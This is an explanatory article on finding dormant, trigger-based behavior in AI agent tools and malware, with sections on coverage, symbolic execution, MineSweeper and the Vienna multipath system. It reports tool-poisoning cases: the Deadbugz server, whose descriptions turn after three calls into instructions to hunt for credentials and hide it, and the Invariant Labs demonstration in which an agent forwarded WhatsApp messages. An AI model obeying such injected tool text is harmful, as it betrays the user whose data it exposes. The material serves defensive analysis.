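# Triggering dormant code paths when testing AI agent tools

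## Why one test run does not show all that a tool can do

Dormant code is code in a program that does not run under the conditions tested. Malware analysts have long had to deal with it, because a virus that attacks on one day of the year looks harmless on all the others. The same problem now arises with the tools that AI agents use. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing one action after another. A tool is code or a service that the agent can call to read data or act on the world, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or delete a folder. To find out what a tool does, someone can run it in a safe place and record what happens, but the record covers only the code that ran.

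Many tools reach agents through MCP servers, which are programs that use a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments the tool accepts. The language model chooses tools based on this information, without seeing their code.

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. According to Agent Skills, the site that publishes the format, an agent first reads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the scripts if needed.

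### Which calls need a person's approval

Some tool calls have effects that matter outside the program, such as deleting files, sending data or spending money. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person should always be able to deny a call. However, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, sampled 1,000 repositories of server code and estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server's side. They also examined 41 popular open-source hosts, the applications and developer kits that run the model and pass on its calls, and found that 32 have no approval step by default.

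With the hosts' present defaults, 60.7% of the pairings of a destructive tool with an application run without any enforced approval. Yao and colleagues calculated that this share would drop to 5.4% if every host asked about every tool not marked as safe. But users would also get far more needless prompts. For tools that look destructive but are not, the share of pairings in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for routine commands. Anthropic uses the figure to argue for its automatic mode, but it is just as good an argument for saving prompts for the calls that matter.

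Whoever sets the rules therefore has to know what each tool can do. Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if at least one way of calling it permanently deletes data, sends a message, transfers money or runs any command the caller chooses. Ruling this out requires knowing what every way of calling the tool does, so a single harmless call is not enough.

A tool's description is an unreliable guide to what its code does. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools and found mismatches in 9.93% of them. The method was right about 97% of the time on 400 cases that the researchers labelled by hand. Roughly a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out. The paper gives the example of a weather tool that also stores the city the user asked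 about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may well have wanted only to improve recommendations, but neither the user nor the model would know about these extra actions.

MCP also has annotations, hints that a server's author can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to clean up old files. Because the delete tool is marked as destructive, the host lists the files for the user before anything happens. The same post warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway.

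### What a sandbox run records

Dynamic analysis means learning what a program does by running it and recording its actions. Analysts usually do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can run without harming real systems. Depending on the equipment, the record can include the files the program opened or changed, the processes it started, the connections it attempted and the output it returned.

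*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, SandScope, which scans MCP tools. It plants distinctive strings in files, settings and arguments, calls the tools, and searches for those strings in the output that a language model would read. It also logs signs of network use. In 4 of 33 repositories, running the code revealed network activity that no tool had declared in its description.

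More often, a tool declared an ability that the runs did not show. In 19 of the 33 repositories, at least one tool declared an ability that could involve outside services, but the runs produced evidence of network use in only 5 of them. Tan and colleagues treat the other 14 as cases where their calls did not exercise the ability, perhaps because they lacked a password, a particular argument or a realistic workspace. These counts also cover only repositories that worked. Of the 91 that the team tried to scan, 56 failed to build, start or answer in time.

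SandScope's choice of calls further limits what a run can show. When it makes up arguments, it sets yes/no options to "yes" and picks the first entry in a menu, so code that depends on a later entry does not run. For safety, it also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing, installing or executing. This is sensible, but it leaves out many of the tools for which a person would most want an approval rule. Tan and colleagues state explicitly that a scan with no findings does not prove there is nothing to find.

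### Branches and triggers

A branch is a point where a program goes one way or another depending on a condition. Each run follows one path, which is a complete sequence of branch choices, and any code off that path stays dormant during that run. The condition that must hold for dormant code to run is its trigger.

Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, describe what analysts did about triggers before they had automatic help. The analyst runs the program in a virtual machine and may see nothing. The next step is to read some of the code, guess which input or setting to change, and run it again, until time or patience gives out or a guess turns out lucky. Many kinds of condition are possible, in harmless programs as well as harmful ones:

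- A date or time. A backup tool that removes copies after thirty days deletes nothing in its first month. One variant of the email worm NetSky attacked only on 26 February 2004, between six and nine in the morning.
- An input value. A file tool deletes only when the caller chooses the delete option. Perfect Keylogger, a commercial program, starts recording keystrokes when the title of the current window contains a chosen word.
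- The state of the machine. A tool empties its cache when the disk is nearly full. Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein (2022), in *TriggerZoo*, give the example of a phone app that secretly takes and sends a photograph if the phone is on a Russian network and has at least two cameras.
- The number of calls. A database tool might tidy its files on every hundredth call. A tool server known as Deadbugz changed after three.
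- A remote command. A support program uploads its logs when the vendor's server requests them. TFN, a program for flooding websites with traffic, starts an attack when a certain network message arrives.
- A condition in natural language. An agent reads a skill's full instructions only when the task matches the description. Those instructions may hold further conditions, such as "if the report is for a customer, email a copy". No line of code tests this one; the language model judges whether it holds.

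Most dormant code has a legitimate purpose. Programs include instructions for handling lost connections, full disks and damaged files, which run only when those problems occur. A delete option that nobody has chosen is also dormant. A logic bomb is harmful dormant code that someone has deliberately placed behind a trigger. The trigger is often an ordinary "if" statement with an unusual condition, and Samhi and colleagues warn that such a condition is difficult to tell from a legitimate one. Their collection of 406 Android apps cannot show how common each kind of trigger is, because the researchers inserted the triggers themselves. For an approval decision, the code's effect matters more than its author's motive, because a legitimate delete option removes files just as thoroughly as a hidden one.

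### How much of a program a test has covered

Coverage is the share of a program that a set of runs has executed, and the figure depends heavily on the unit counted. Function coverage is the share of functions (named blocks of code) that ran at least once, and line coverage is the same for single lines. Branch coverage counts the ways out of each branch, such as the two outcomes of a yes/no check. Path coverage counts complete paths from start to finish.

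For example, a clean-up tool might make ten independent yes/no checks in a row and then always call its purge routine. The tool carries out one extra step after each yes and none after a no. The purge routine contains no checks and only passes the chosen folder and settings to a file library, which does not count as part of the tool. An analyst tests the tool twice, once with every answer yes and once with every answer no.

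| Measure | After the all-yes run | After both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | all | all |
| Lines | all | all |
| Ways out of branches | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Paths | 1 of 1,024 | 2 of 1,024 |

The test is complete on the first three measures. But each check doubles the number of paths, so ten checks give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, paths. The analyst has seen two of them.

Suppose a yes at check 3 selects the live folder instead of a scratch copy, a yes at check 5 makes a backup, and a yes at check 7 turns off dry-run mode, in which the tool only lists what it would delete. The tool then destroys live files without a backup when the answers to checks 3, 5 and 7 are yes, no and yes. The other seven answers make no difference, so this happens on 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, of the 1,024 paths. The analyst's two tests together run every line of the tool but miss this combination. The all-yes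 run backs up the live files before deleting them, and the all-no run doesn't touch the live folder.

At one second per run, trying every path takes about 17 minutes for a program with ten yes-or-no checks, 12 days for twenty and 34 years for thirty. If a loop can repeat any number of times, the number of paths is infinite. Real programs have somewhat fewer possible paths than these figures suggest, because their checks are rarely independent. For example, if one check is whether the disk is full and another is whether it is empty, no input gives yes to both. A path that no real input could make the program take is called an infeasible path.

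### Ways of reaching more code

Random answers would work fairly well for testing the clean-up tool. If each check were a coin toss, one run in eight would lose live files, and the chance of at least one such loss in ten runs would be about 74%. Fuzzing builds on this idea by running a program on many generated inputs and watching what happens. It is much less likely to find narrow triggers. If the purge depended on one particular eight-digit code, a random guess would have a one in 100 million chance of being right.

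Working backwards from the condition helps with narrow triggers. Symbolic execution follows a program with unknowns in place of input values and collects the conditions on each path. A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or shows that none exist, can then supply an input that leads down a given path, such as the eight-digit code. Concolic execution runs the program on real values while also collecting the symbolic conditions, which a solver can use to work out new inputs.

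A single run of a program takes only one branch at each decision point, whereas multipath execution explores several branches in turn. Forced execution makes a program take a chosen branch even if the condition for that branch isn't met. It needs no valid input, but it can send the program down an infeasible path and produce an effect that could never occur in real use.

No combination of these methods can find every trigger in every program. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly in all cases. Brumley and colleagues derive this from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose a method could always determine whether a program can delete a file. Take any program that deletes nothing, fix its input, and add a final step that deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if the original program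 finishes, so the method would also determine whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

The proof is about the set of all programs, and particular programs can be much easier to analyze. For example, an analyst can settle the question for the clean-up tool by running all 1,024 paths.

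## Deadbugz: a tool server that changed after three calls

In August 2026, Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, found someone trying to get a malicious MCP server into other people's software projects. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes the server, which was named productivity-suite and had two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarizing it. Both tools worked, but after three tool calls the server began sending different descriptions of them, which instructed the agent to search the user's machine for login credentials and hide this from the user.

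On the evening of 10 August (UTC), one GitHub account opened 23 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or reject, in 74 minutes. The projects were unrelated, though all involved AI, MCP or developer tools. Seventeen of the requests added the server's web address to a project's MCP configuration, the file that lists the servers an agent should connect to. Four changed the configuration to run a hidden Python file on the user's computer, and two proposed adding the server to a directory or list.

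Adding one more server to a settings file looks routine. Seventeen of the requests added a web address and did not include the server's code, so even a careful reader would not have found the trigger in them. Fogel names no victims. By the time of Fogel's review, 19 requests had been closed without a merge through GitHub and the other four were still open.

### The counter and what it changes

The server counts the tool calls from each client, the program that connects to it on the agent's behalf. Once a client's count reaches three, the server changes its responses to requests for the tool list, which includes the tools' descriptions. It also changes its responses to requests for a prompt, a ready-made text that a server can offer for use with a model. The new responses contain instructions to look for SSH keys (which give access to other computers), credentials for Amazon's cloud service,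 the history of typed commands, and the settings of Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers.

Pillar's researchers confirmed this using only harmless requests. They sent the live server three ordinary pieces of text and got normal results. Then they requested a prompt, and the server returned the instructions to look for credentials. The account behind the pull requests had also published the server's source code, which contained the same threshold and altered text.

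The trigger was easy to confirm because the published Deadbugz code shows the three-call threshold. The code can also optionally notify the operator when a client connects, makes its first call, and reaches the threshold. With most remote servers, testers can't read the code, so they can't know how many calls, if any, will trigger a change.

### Why a short test misses it

A tester who connects to the server, reads the tool list and calls each of the two tools once would miss the change, because it takes three calls to trigger. Even after a third call, the altered text arrives only when the client next requests the tool list or a prompt. A tester who made a hundred calls but looked only at the formatted text and the summaries would still miss it. The server also counts calls separately for each client, so calls from several test clients might not count toward the same total.

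These conditions are easy to meet in normal use. A user can make three calls to the server in a morning of working with an agent. The server also declares support for a standard feature that lets compatible clients refresh their copy of the tool list, so the new text can reach the model without the user doing anything. Some scanners now request the tool list twice for this reason.

### Instructions that matter only if an agent follows them

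The hidden part of Deadbugz is text for a language model. In the mechanism Fogel describes, the agent would search for key files on the user's machine with its own tools, and the server would not open any itself. A sandbox around the server would therefore record some outgoing text but no theft.

The new text can cause damage only if the client fetches it and shows it to the model, and the model follows it. The agent also needs a tool that can read the files, and the host and the user must both fail to stop it. The security company Island makes a similar point about a tool description that contained an order to keep a log secret, which mattered only if the host exposed the tool, the agent called it and the model obeyed. Fogel reports no experiment on how often agents obey the Deadbugz text, so the likely harm is unknown even though the trigger is known exactly.

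An earlier demonstration shows that agents can obey such text. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that they controlled. The second server offered a tool that gave a random fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless on the server's first launch, but on the second it instructed the agent to redirect WhatsApp messages to another number and include the user's earlier messages.

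In a test with the programming tool Cursor, the agent did this without calling the fact-of-the-day tool. It only had to be connected to both servers, so Island's second condition does not always apply. The user still had to approve each message, but the confirmation window showed the stolen text only if the user scrolled sideways. Invariant Labs concludes that isolating the server does not prevent this attack, because it works through the agent's readiness to follow instructions.

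### Asking again when a definition changes

Fogel advises the makers of MCP clients to fingerprint each tool's definition when the user approves it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. If the fingerprint later differs, the client should show the change and ask for approval again before the tool can influence sensitive actions. Fogel also wants fixed rules for actions such as reading credentials or sending email, whatever a tool's description contains. In April 2025, sixteen months before Deadbugz, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, similarly advised that clients show users the descriptions and alert them to any change.

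With this approach, nobody has to guess the trigger. Whether the description changes after three calls or three hundred, the fingerprints will differ the next time the client fetches the list. However, a fingerprint of tool definitions does not cover prompts, and Pillar received the instructions in its test through a prompt.

Few clients, if any, seem to do even part of this. *SchemaCaps* (Banerjee, 2026) examined whether eight MCP clients and scanners ask for approval again when a tool's input schema, the formal list of arguments it accepts, becomes wider. It found no sign of this related safeguard in any of them, though the evidence was inconclusive for two.

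One reason may be the number of prompts. Banerjee counted the changes to existing tools across 604 releases of 39 public servers. Asking users to approve a tool again after every change to its schema or description would have meant 2,004 prompts, or about 51 per server. Checking only schemas would reduce this to 1,197, and Banerjee's own rule, which requires approval only when a new schema allows something the old one did not, would reduce it to 645. But both ignore descriptions, which is where Deadbugz put its instructions. Checking schemas and descriptions would catch the change, but it would mean many more prompts for users who, according to Anthropic's figures, already approve nearly all of them.

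### Harm without a new description

Fingerprinting a tool's definition cannot detect a change made only to the code behind it. Such a change happened in September 2025 to postmark-mcp, a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package let agents send email through the service Postmark, but it was an imitation that someone outside the company had published under Postmark's name. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of outgoing email to an outside address. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reports no other notable difference between the last clean version and version 1.0.18, so the tool's name, description and arguments gave no sign of the change.

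Koi, the security company that discovered the added line, warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Here the harmless versions lasted only about two days, since Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. Koi also guessed that around 300 organizations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but installed copies kept working.

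Software can also change its behavior without any change to its code. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, describes software libraries whose destructive code runs only after a set date. The security company Socket found them on NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's .NET programming platform, where one publisher had posted them in 2023 and 2024. Together they had 9,488 downloads. They are not agent tools, but a tool's author could build on a library like these without knowing what it contains.

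Most of the nine packages help programs work with databases. Among thousands of lines of working code, about 20 check the date whenever the program sends a query. The trigger date is 8 August 2027 in one package and 29 November 2028 in others. Once a package's trigger date passes, each query has a 20% chance of shutting down the application. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that the packages are no longer on the registry. Any copies still in use have not reached their trigger dates.

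One of the nine, Sharp7Extend, is for programs that control industrial machines. It shuts them down from the first day, again with a 20% chance per operation, and its date, 6 June 2028, is when the shutdowns end rather than when they start. It also makes 80% of commands that write values to a machine fail while appearing to succeed, starting 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts.

The last case is a pair of fake MCP servers that the security company Apiiro reported in November 2026. They posed as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), they start their malware on Windows as soon as an agent launches them. An approval prompt for a tool call would therefore have come too late, and the malware doesn't need the model to do anything. One part of the malware steals data, and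 another replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one of the attackers' addresses. Those addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November, although this total counts all incoming money, not only victims' losses.

The two servers belonged to a larger operation. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the operation had 36 live repositories at the time of Apiiro's report, including trading bots and wallet tools. Most of the accounts that had starred, copied or posted on these repositories looked fake, so their popularity on GitHub was not evidence that they were safe.

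### What a run of the first version could have revealed

| Case | What sets off the harm | Could a run of the first version show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadbugz | Three calls by one client | Yes, if the tester then requests the tool list or a prompt |
| Invariant Labs demonstration | The second launch | Yes, if the tester launches the server twice and reads both descriptions |
| postmark-mcp | An update | No, because the harmful line is not there yet |
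| NuGet database packages | A date in 2027 or 2028 | Yes, if the tester moves the clock forward and sends several queries |
| Sharp7Extend | Use before June 2028; for failed writes, 30 to 90 minutes of running | Yes, with repeated operations and a long enough run |
| Fake exchange servers | The launch itself | Yes, on Windows with a network connection |

To reproduce the second launch in the Invariant Labs demonstration, a sandbox would probably have to keep whatever the server stored during the first. Many sandboxes reset between launches, which is safer but could make every launch look like the first.

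With postmark-mcp, a tester would have had to run version 1.0.16 or later. The code that Snyk published shows that the server stops at once without a Postmark access token, so a sandbox would need an account or a convincing substitute. The blind copy travels as one extra field in the normal request to Postmark, so a log of network destinations would look normal, and the agent gets back only a message that the email was sent. The tester would have to read the contents of the request. The server also has two tools for sending email, and in Snyk's copy of version 1.0.18 only one of them contains the extra line.

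If the first releases already contained the date triggers, a tester would need to move the clock forward and then run repeated queries. A single query after the trigger date has an 80% chance of showing nothing. With ten queries, the chance of at least one shutdown is about 89%, and with twenty it is about 99%. No single date works for the whole set, because Sharp7Extend stops its shutdowns in June 2028 and several of the database packages don't begin theirs until that November. To catch the failed writes as well, a tester would have to keep Sharp7Extend running for more than 90 minutes and check whether the values reached the machine, since the program reports success either way.

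The fake exchange servers are the easiest of these to catch with a sandbox, and Apiiro observed them in an isolated test. The server fetched its encrypted malware about 18 seconds after launch, without needing a tool call. A sandbox with no network connection would have recorded the attempt to fetch the malware but not what the malware does.

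## MineSweeper: solving for the input that sets off hidden behavior

A tester has to know a trigger date before moving the clock past it. MineSweeper, a research system that Brumley and colleagues described in a 2008 book chapter, works out such dates from the program. It uses concolic execution and treats only the values that might form a trigger as unknowns.

Earlier concolic systems looked for bugs and needed a program's source code. MineSweeper works on binaries, the machine code a computer runs, which is usually all a malware analyst has. Brumley and colleagues believed it was the first system to do this. They credit a 2006 tool with an earlier search for time triggers, but that tool could not follow a program's branches and left much of the work to people. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda independently developed a similar method at about the same time, described in *Exploring Multiple Execution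 Paths for Malware Analysis*. Their system returns to a saved snapshot to take another branch, whereas MineSweeper reruns the program from the start.

### The search, step by step

1. The analyst chooses trigger types, which are sources of input that might decide whether hidden code runs. They can include the system clock, the keyboard, network messages or the result of any library function.
2. MineSweeper starts the program. Each time the program reads an input of a chosen type, MineSweeper puts symbols, or named unknowns, in place of the values. Anything the program computes from a symbol becomes a formula, and everything else runs on ordinary numbers.
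3. At each branch that depends on a symbol, MineSweeper writes two path conditions, one for each way out. A path condition lists everything that must be true of the input for the program to take that path.
4. The solver checks both conditions. If an input can satisfy a condition, the solver supplies an example and the path joins a queue. If no input can, the path is infeasible and MineSweeper drops it.
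5. MineSweeper runs the original program with the solver's values in a controlled environment, where the analyst can watch the effects. If the trigger is a date, for instance, it intercepts the program's request for the time and returns the solved date.
6. MineSweeper picks the next path from the queue and continues from step 2.

Each reading of the clock gets its own symbols, so the solver can choose different times for the first and second readings. In principle this could also deal with delays like the one in Sharp7Extend, which waits 30 to 90 minutes before making commands fail. If a program measures its delay by comparing two clock readings, the solver can supply readings far enough apart that testers don't have to wait.

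MineSweeper translates each machine instruction it runs symbolically into a simpler language that spells out all the instruction's side effects, because later branches may depend on them. On the x86 processors used in most PCs, for example, an instruction that adds two numbers also records whether the result was too large to fit. The translator accounts for about 29,000 of the system's 41,000 lines of code.

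MineSweeper does this while the program runs inside an emulator, software that imitates a whole computer. This helps with packed programs, whose code is compressed in the file and hard to read there. A packed program has to unpack itself to run, and MineSweeper then works on the unpacked instructions.

### An attack at 10:06 on 9 November

The chapter's example is a small program modelled on the email worm MyDoom. It gets the time from Windows and checks the day, hour, month and minute, in that order. It attacks a website only if all four match 10:06 on 9 November.

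Suppose an analyst runs it on 3 March. The program finds that the day is not 9 and stops. With the clock as a trigger type, MineSweeper writes two path conditions at this first check, "day = 9" and "day ≠ 9", and the solver reports that both are possible. MineSweeper follows the first to the check on the hour, where the conditions become "day = 9 ∧ hour = 10" and "day = 9 ∧ hour ≠ 10". The symbol ∧ means "and". Two checks later, the path condition for the attack is complete:

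day = 9 ∧ hour = 10 ∧ month = 11 ∧ minute = 6

This is easy to solve because each part gives a single value. MineSweeper runs the program again with the time set to 10:06 on 9 November, and the attack code runs. The program has only five paths, one for the attack and one for each check that can fail.

Brumley and colleagues dismiss random testing as hopelessly inefficient for such triggers. If a tester picks the month, day, hour and minute independently, there are 12 × 31 × 24 × 60 = 535,680 combinations (including a few impossible dates, such as 31 February), and only one sets off the attack. At one guess per second, finding it would take about six days on average. If the program also checked the year, and the tester picked from 20 years, the average would rise to about four months, while the solver would have only one more condition to satisfy.

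However, blind guessing is a weak baseline. A tester who can see how many checks each guess passes could find the right day first, then the hour, the month and the minute, in at most 31 + 24 + 12 + 60 = 127 runs. The solver's advantage is much larger when a single check tests the whole value at once, as with an eight-digit code, because a wrong guess then doesn't show which digits are right.

The solver could also report a path as feasible when no working clock would trigger it. MineSweeper's symbols stand for bytes in memory, and a byte meant to hold the month can hold 13 unless someone adds the rules of the calendar as constraints.

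### Tests on four real programs

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on two email worms, a commercial keylogger and TFN, the program for flooding websites with traffic.

| Program | Unknown input | Total time | Solver's share of the time | Branches that depend on the input | Instructions run symbolically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom | Clock | 28 min | 2.2 min | 11 | 14 per million |
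| NetSky | Clock | 9 min | 0.3 min | 6 | 4 per million |
| Perfect Keylogger | Window title | 2 min | under 0.1 min | 2 | 51 per million |
| TFN | Network messages | 21 min | 6.5 min | 14 | 5 per million |

The last column helps explain why the method was fast enough to use. Symbolic execution is slow, but very few of a program's instructions handle the date or the window title. The rest can run on ordinary numbers, which also keeps the formulas short. The number of branches is also small, because MineSweeper doesn't have to explore the many that don't depend on the chosen input.

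In NetSky, three of the six branches check the date and three check the hour. If the time does not match, the worm goes back and checks again. In MyDoom, the solver found two attack dates, 1 and 3 February 2004, and the date the worm stops spreading, 12 February. The security company Symantec had published the same dates. Brumley and colleagues report that MineSweeper found all the already known trigger-based behavior in the two worms and the keylogger. They also report that it found the commands TFN responds to, though they tested a version they had adapted from Linux to Windows.

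The researchers tested MineSweeper on only four programs, and they already knew what most of them did. The tests can't show how often MineSweeper would miss an unknown trigger. They also didn't include harmless programs, which have date checks and network commands too. MineSweeper reports a condition for each branch it opens and shows what the code does, but a person still has to decide whether the behavior is a problem.

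Much later, Botacin, in *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution for Multipath Malware Tracing*, tried concolic execution on about 21,000 malware samples, using newer tools than MineSweeper. It worked on only about 10% of the samples and found more than one path in 1.5%. A major reason was that the tools had models for fewer than 1% of the Windows functions that the samples called. When the method worked, it took 84 minutes per sample and found 18 paths on average, or about one path every five minutes. An ordinary sandbox run in the same study took five minutes and followed one path. The main obstacle was therefore getting the method to run on varied programs.

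### What the analyst has to supply

MineSweeper treats an input as unknown only if its type is on the analyst's list. If the list contains only the clock, behavior triggered by a network message stays hidden, because the program keeps receiving ordinary messages. MineSweeper can also detect input sources and present each one to the analyst, and in all four tests these included the right source. The analyst must still specify where in memory the values arrive, but this is usually in the documentation for Windows functions.

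One trigger type may not be enough for programs like the NuGet database packages, whose shutdowns depend on a random number as well as the date. An analyst who listed only the clock could find the date and still see nothing happen. With the random number on the list as well, a solver could choose a value that causes the shutdown. (MineSweeper itself was built for ordinary Windows programs, not .NET libraries.)

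*On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) tested this limit with small purpose-written programs. One runs its hidden code only if the operating system assigns it process number 4096. Three popular tools, KLEE, Triton and Angr, failed on all seven programs whose trigger was an input that nobody had declared as unknown.

Text comparisons can also require help from the analyst. Perfect Keylogger searches the window title for a chosen word by calling a standard function that compares one character at a time. Each comparison is a branch, and MineSweeper made very slow progress when it began to explore them all. The researchers then replaced the function with a summary, which describes what the function does without its internal branches. With the summary, MineSweeper found the trigger in about two minutes. The time in the table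 therefore excludes the slow first attempt and the work of writing the summary. Other programs that call the same function can reuse the summary, but MineSweeper also needs one for any operating-system call that receives an unknown value.

MineSweeper needs the program itself, so an analyst with only the web address of a remote server like Deadbugz could not use it.

### Loops and long inputs

Because loops can give a program infinitely many paths, the order of the search matters. MineSweeper tries new branches first and puts further repetitions of a loop at the end of its queue. Brumley and colleagues found that this order uncovered malicious behavior fastest in their examples. But it can reach a trigger late if the program has to repeat a loop many times first.

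A counter like the one in Deadbugz would be a mild case if the analyst had the server's code in a form the tool could run. The server handles messages in a loop, so the tool would have to explore three passes in which the message is a tool call. If the threshold were three hundred, the tool would reach the change much later. Inputs of unlimited length raise the same problem, and a person may have to state general rules about what the loop does before the tool can handle them.

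None of the three tools that Xu and colleagues tested solved any of their five loop programs. One of these programs adds 94 to a digit the user types, then repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The hidden code runs if this takes exactly 25 steps. Checking all ten digits by hand shows that 4 through 8 set it off. A randomly chosen digit would therefore work half the time, so a trigger doesn't have to be rare to defeat these tools.

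### Conditions the solver cannot solve

Sometimes the solver runs out of time or memory before it can decide whether a path condition can be satisfied. There are often far too many possible values to try them all, even though each path is finite and each unknown has a limited number of values. Brumley and colleagues found that even conditions involving division could take much longer to solve.

Hash functions are a harder case. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length, and secure ones are designed so that working backwards from the number to the input is impractical. Brumley and colleagues give the example of a program that hashes its input with SHA-1 and attacks only if the result equals a stored number. The condition is easy to write down, but the solver has no efficient way to find an input that satisfies it.

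Guessing still works if the input is short. In a similar program by Xu and colleagues, the hidden code depends on the hash of a single character, so trying all 256 possible values would find it. None of the three tools found the code. If the input were a long random password, neither guessing nor solving would help.

MineSweeper's design lets analysts swap in a better solver, which can reduce the number of failures. In *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) ran a newer version of KLEE, with the same solver as MineSweeper, on 53 of these small test programs. It reached the hidden code in 20. Their own system, which uses a language model to write helper code for the parts that solvers find hard, reached it in up to 50.

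When the solver fails to solve a condition, MineSweeper moves on to other paths. Brumley and colleagues argue that the unsolved condition is still useful to an analyst, because it is exactly what must be true for the hidden code to run. The analyst would probably find it even harder to solve than the solver did, but might recognize it as a password check and look for the password elsewhere.

They also suggest continuing past the check as if the condition were true, although they report no test of this. In the SHA-1 example, the attack code doesn't use the secret input, so the analyst could run the code without it and see the attack, but would not learn which input sets it off, or whether any input can. If the hidden code did use the secret, for example as the name of a folder to delete, the run would not show the real effect because that name would be missing. Still, knowing that a tool contains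 working code for deleting folders may be enough to decide whether it should need approval.

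## The Vienna multipath system: rewinding a program to take the other branch

Moser and colleagues built their multipath system at the Technical University of Vienna in 2007. It saves a program's state at a branch, lets the run finish, then restores the saved state and changes the input so that the program takes the other branch. The researchers tested it on 308 malware samples, compared with MineSweeper's four, so their results give a better idea of how much a single run misses.

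### Three values of x

The system runs a Windows program in an emulator. It labels each value the program reads from certain sources, including the clock, files, the network and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The labels follow the values as the program copies them or calculates with them. When a branch depends on a labeled value, the system saves a snapshot of the program's memory and the processor's state.

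The paper's example is a program that reads a number, x, prints "ok" if x is greater than 0 and less than 2, and then exits. Suppose the first input is 2.

1. **x = 2.** The first check asks whether x is greater than 0. The system saves a snapshot and records that x > 0 on this path. The second check asks whether x is less than 2. The system saves another snapshot, the check fails, and the program tries to exit.
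2. **x = 1.** The system blocks the exit and restores the second snapshot. To pass the second check, x must be less than 2, and the first check still requires x > 0. A constraint solver finds the value 1. The program prints "ok" and tries to exit again.
3. **x = 0.** The system restores the first snapshot. To fail the first check, x must be 0 or less, and the solver picks 0. The program exits, and the analysis ends because no snapshots are left.

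The final report lists the "ok" output with its condition, x = 1. The system always returns to the most recent snapshot first, so if time runs out, it leaves the alternatives to the program's earliest decisions untried.

Some conditions never lead to a snapshot. For example, a simple counter of tool calls would get no label, because the program increases it by one with each call, whatever the message contains.

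### Changing a value and everything computed from it

By the time a program reaches a branch, it may have copied the input or used it in calculations. In another of the paper's examples, a program copies a number, compares the copy with a secret value, and later prints the original. If the system changed only the copy to match the secret value, the program would pass the check and then print the old number, which could never happen in a real run.

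The system therefore records how labeled values depend on each other. Suppose a program reads the text "00", converts it to a number and checks whether the number is 82. Computers store the digits 0 to 9 as the character codes 48 to 57, so the program calculates

number = 10 × (first code − 48) + (second code − 48)

The solver sets the number to 82 and finds the codes 56 and 50, which stand for "8" and "2". The system then changes the text, the number and all the intermediate results together.

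This works only for linear relationships, in which the program adds or subtracts labeled values or multiplies them by constants. If a program looks up a value in a table or manipulates its individual bits, the system can't update everything consistently and skips the other branch. Harmless programs also use such operations, for example to convert letters to lower case.

Moser and colleagues suggest a more powerful solver, which would help in some of these cases but not with secure hash functions. They also suggest changing only the tested value and accepting the inconsistency. This would reach more code, but the analyst would no longer learn which input leads there, and the program might crash or behave in a way no real input could cause. X-Force and PMP, two later systems, force branches without looking for a valid input.

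### How much more code the system reached

An antivirus company had collected the 308 samples, which came from 92 malware families, and the researchers used every sample they received. Of these, 229 read at least one labeled source, most often the clock or the network (134 samples each). In 172 samples, a labeled value also decided a branch, so the system had other paths to try.

Moser and colleagues measured the gain in basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run together. They compared the blocks covered on all explored paths with those covered in one ordinary run.

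| Increase in basic blocks covered | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 21 |
| 10–50% | 71 |
| 50–200% | 37 |
| Over 200% | 43 |

The increase was over 10% in 151 samples, about half of the original 308. The largest was 3,413.58%, for the worm Plexus.B, which runs its harmful code only if its own file name contains "upu.exe". The test file had a different name, so the ordinary run missed nearly everything.

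These percentages are increases over one ordinary run, so an increase of 200% could mean going from 1% of the program to 3%, or from 30% to 90%. They still put an upper limit on how much of the program the ordinary run covered. For Plexus.B, the system reached about 35 times as many blocks as the ordinary run, so that run covered at most 2.8% of the program. By the same reasoning, the ordinary run covered less than a third of each of the 43 samples in the last row.

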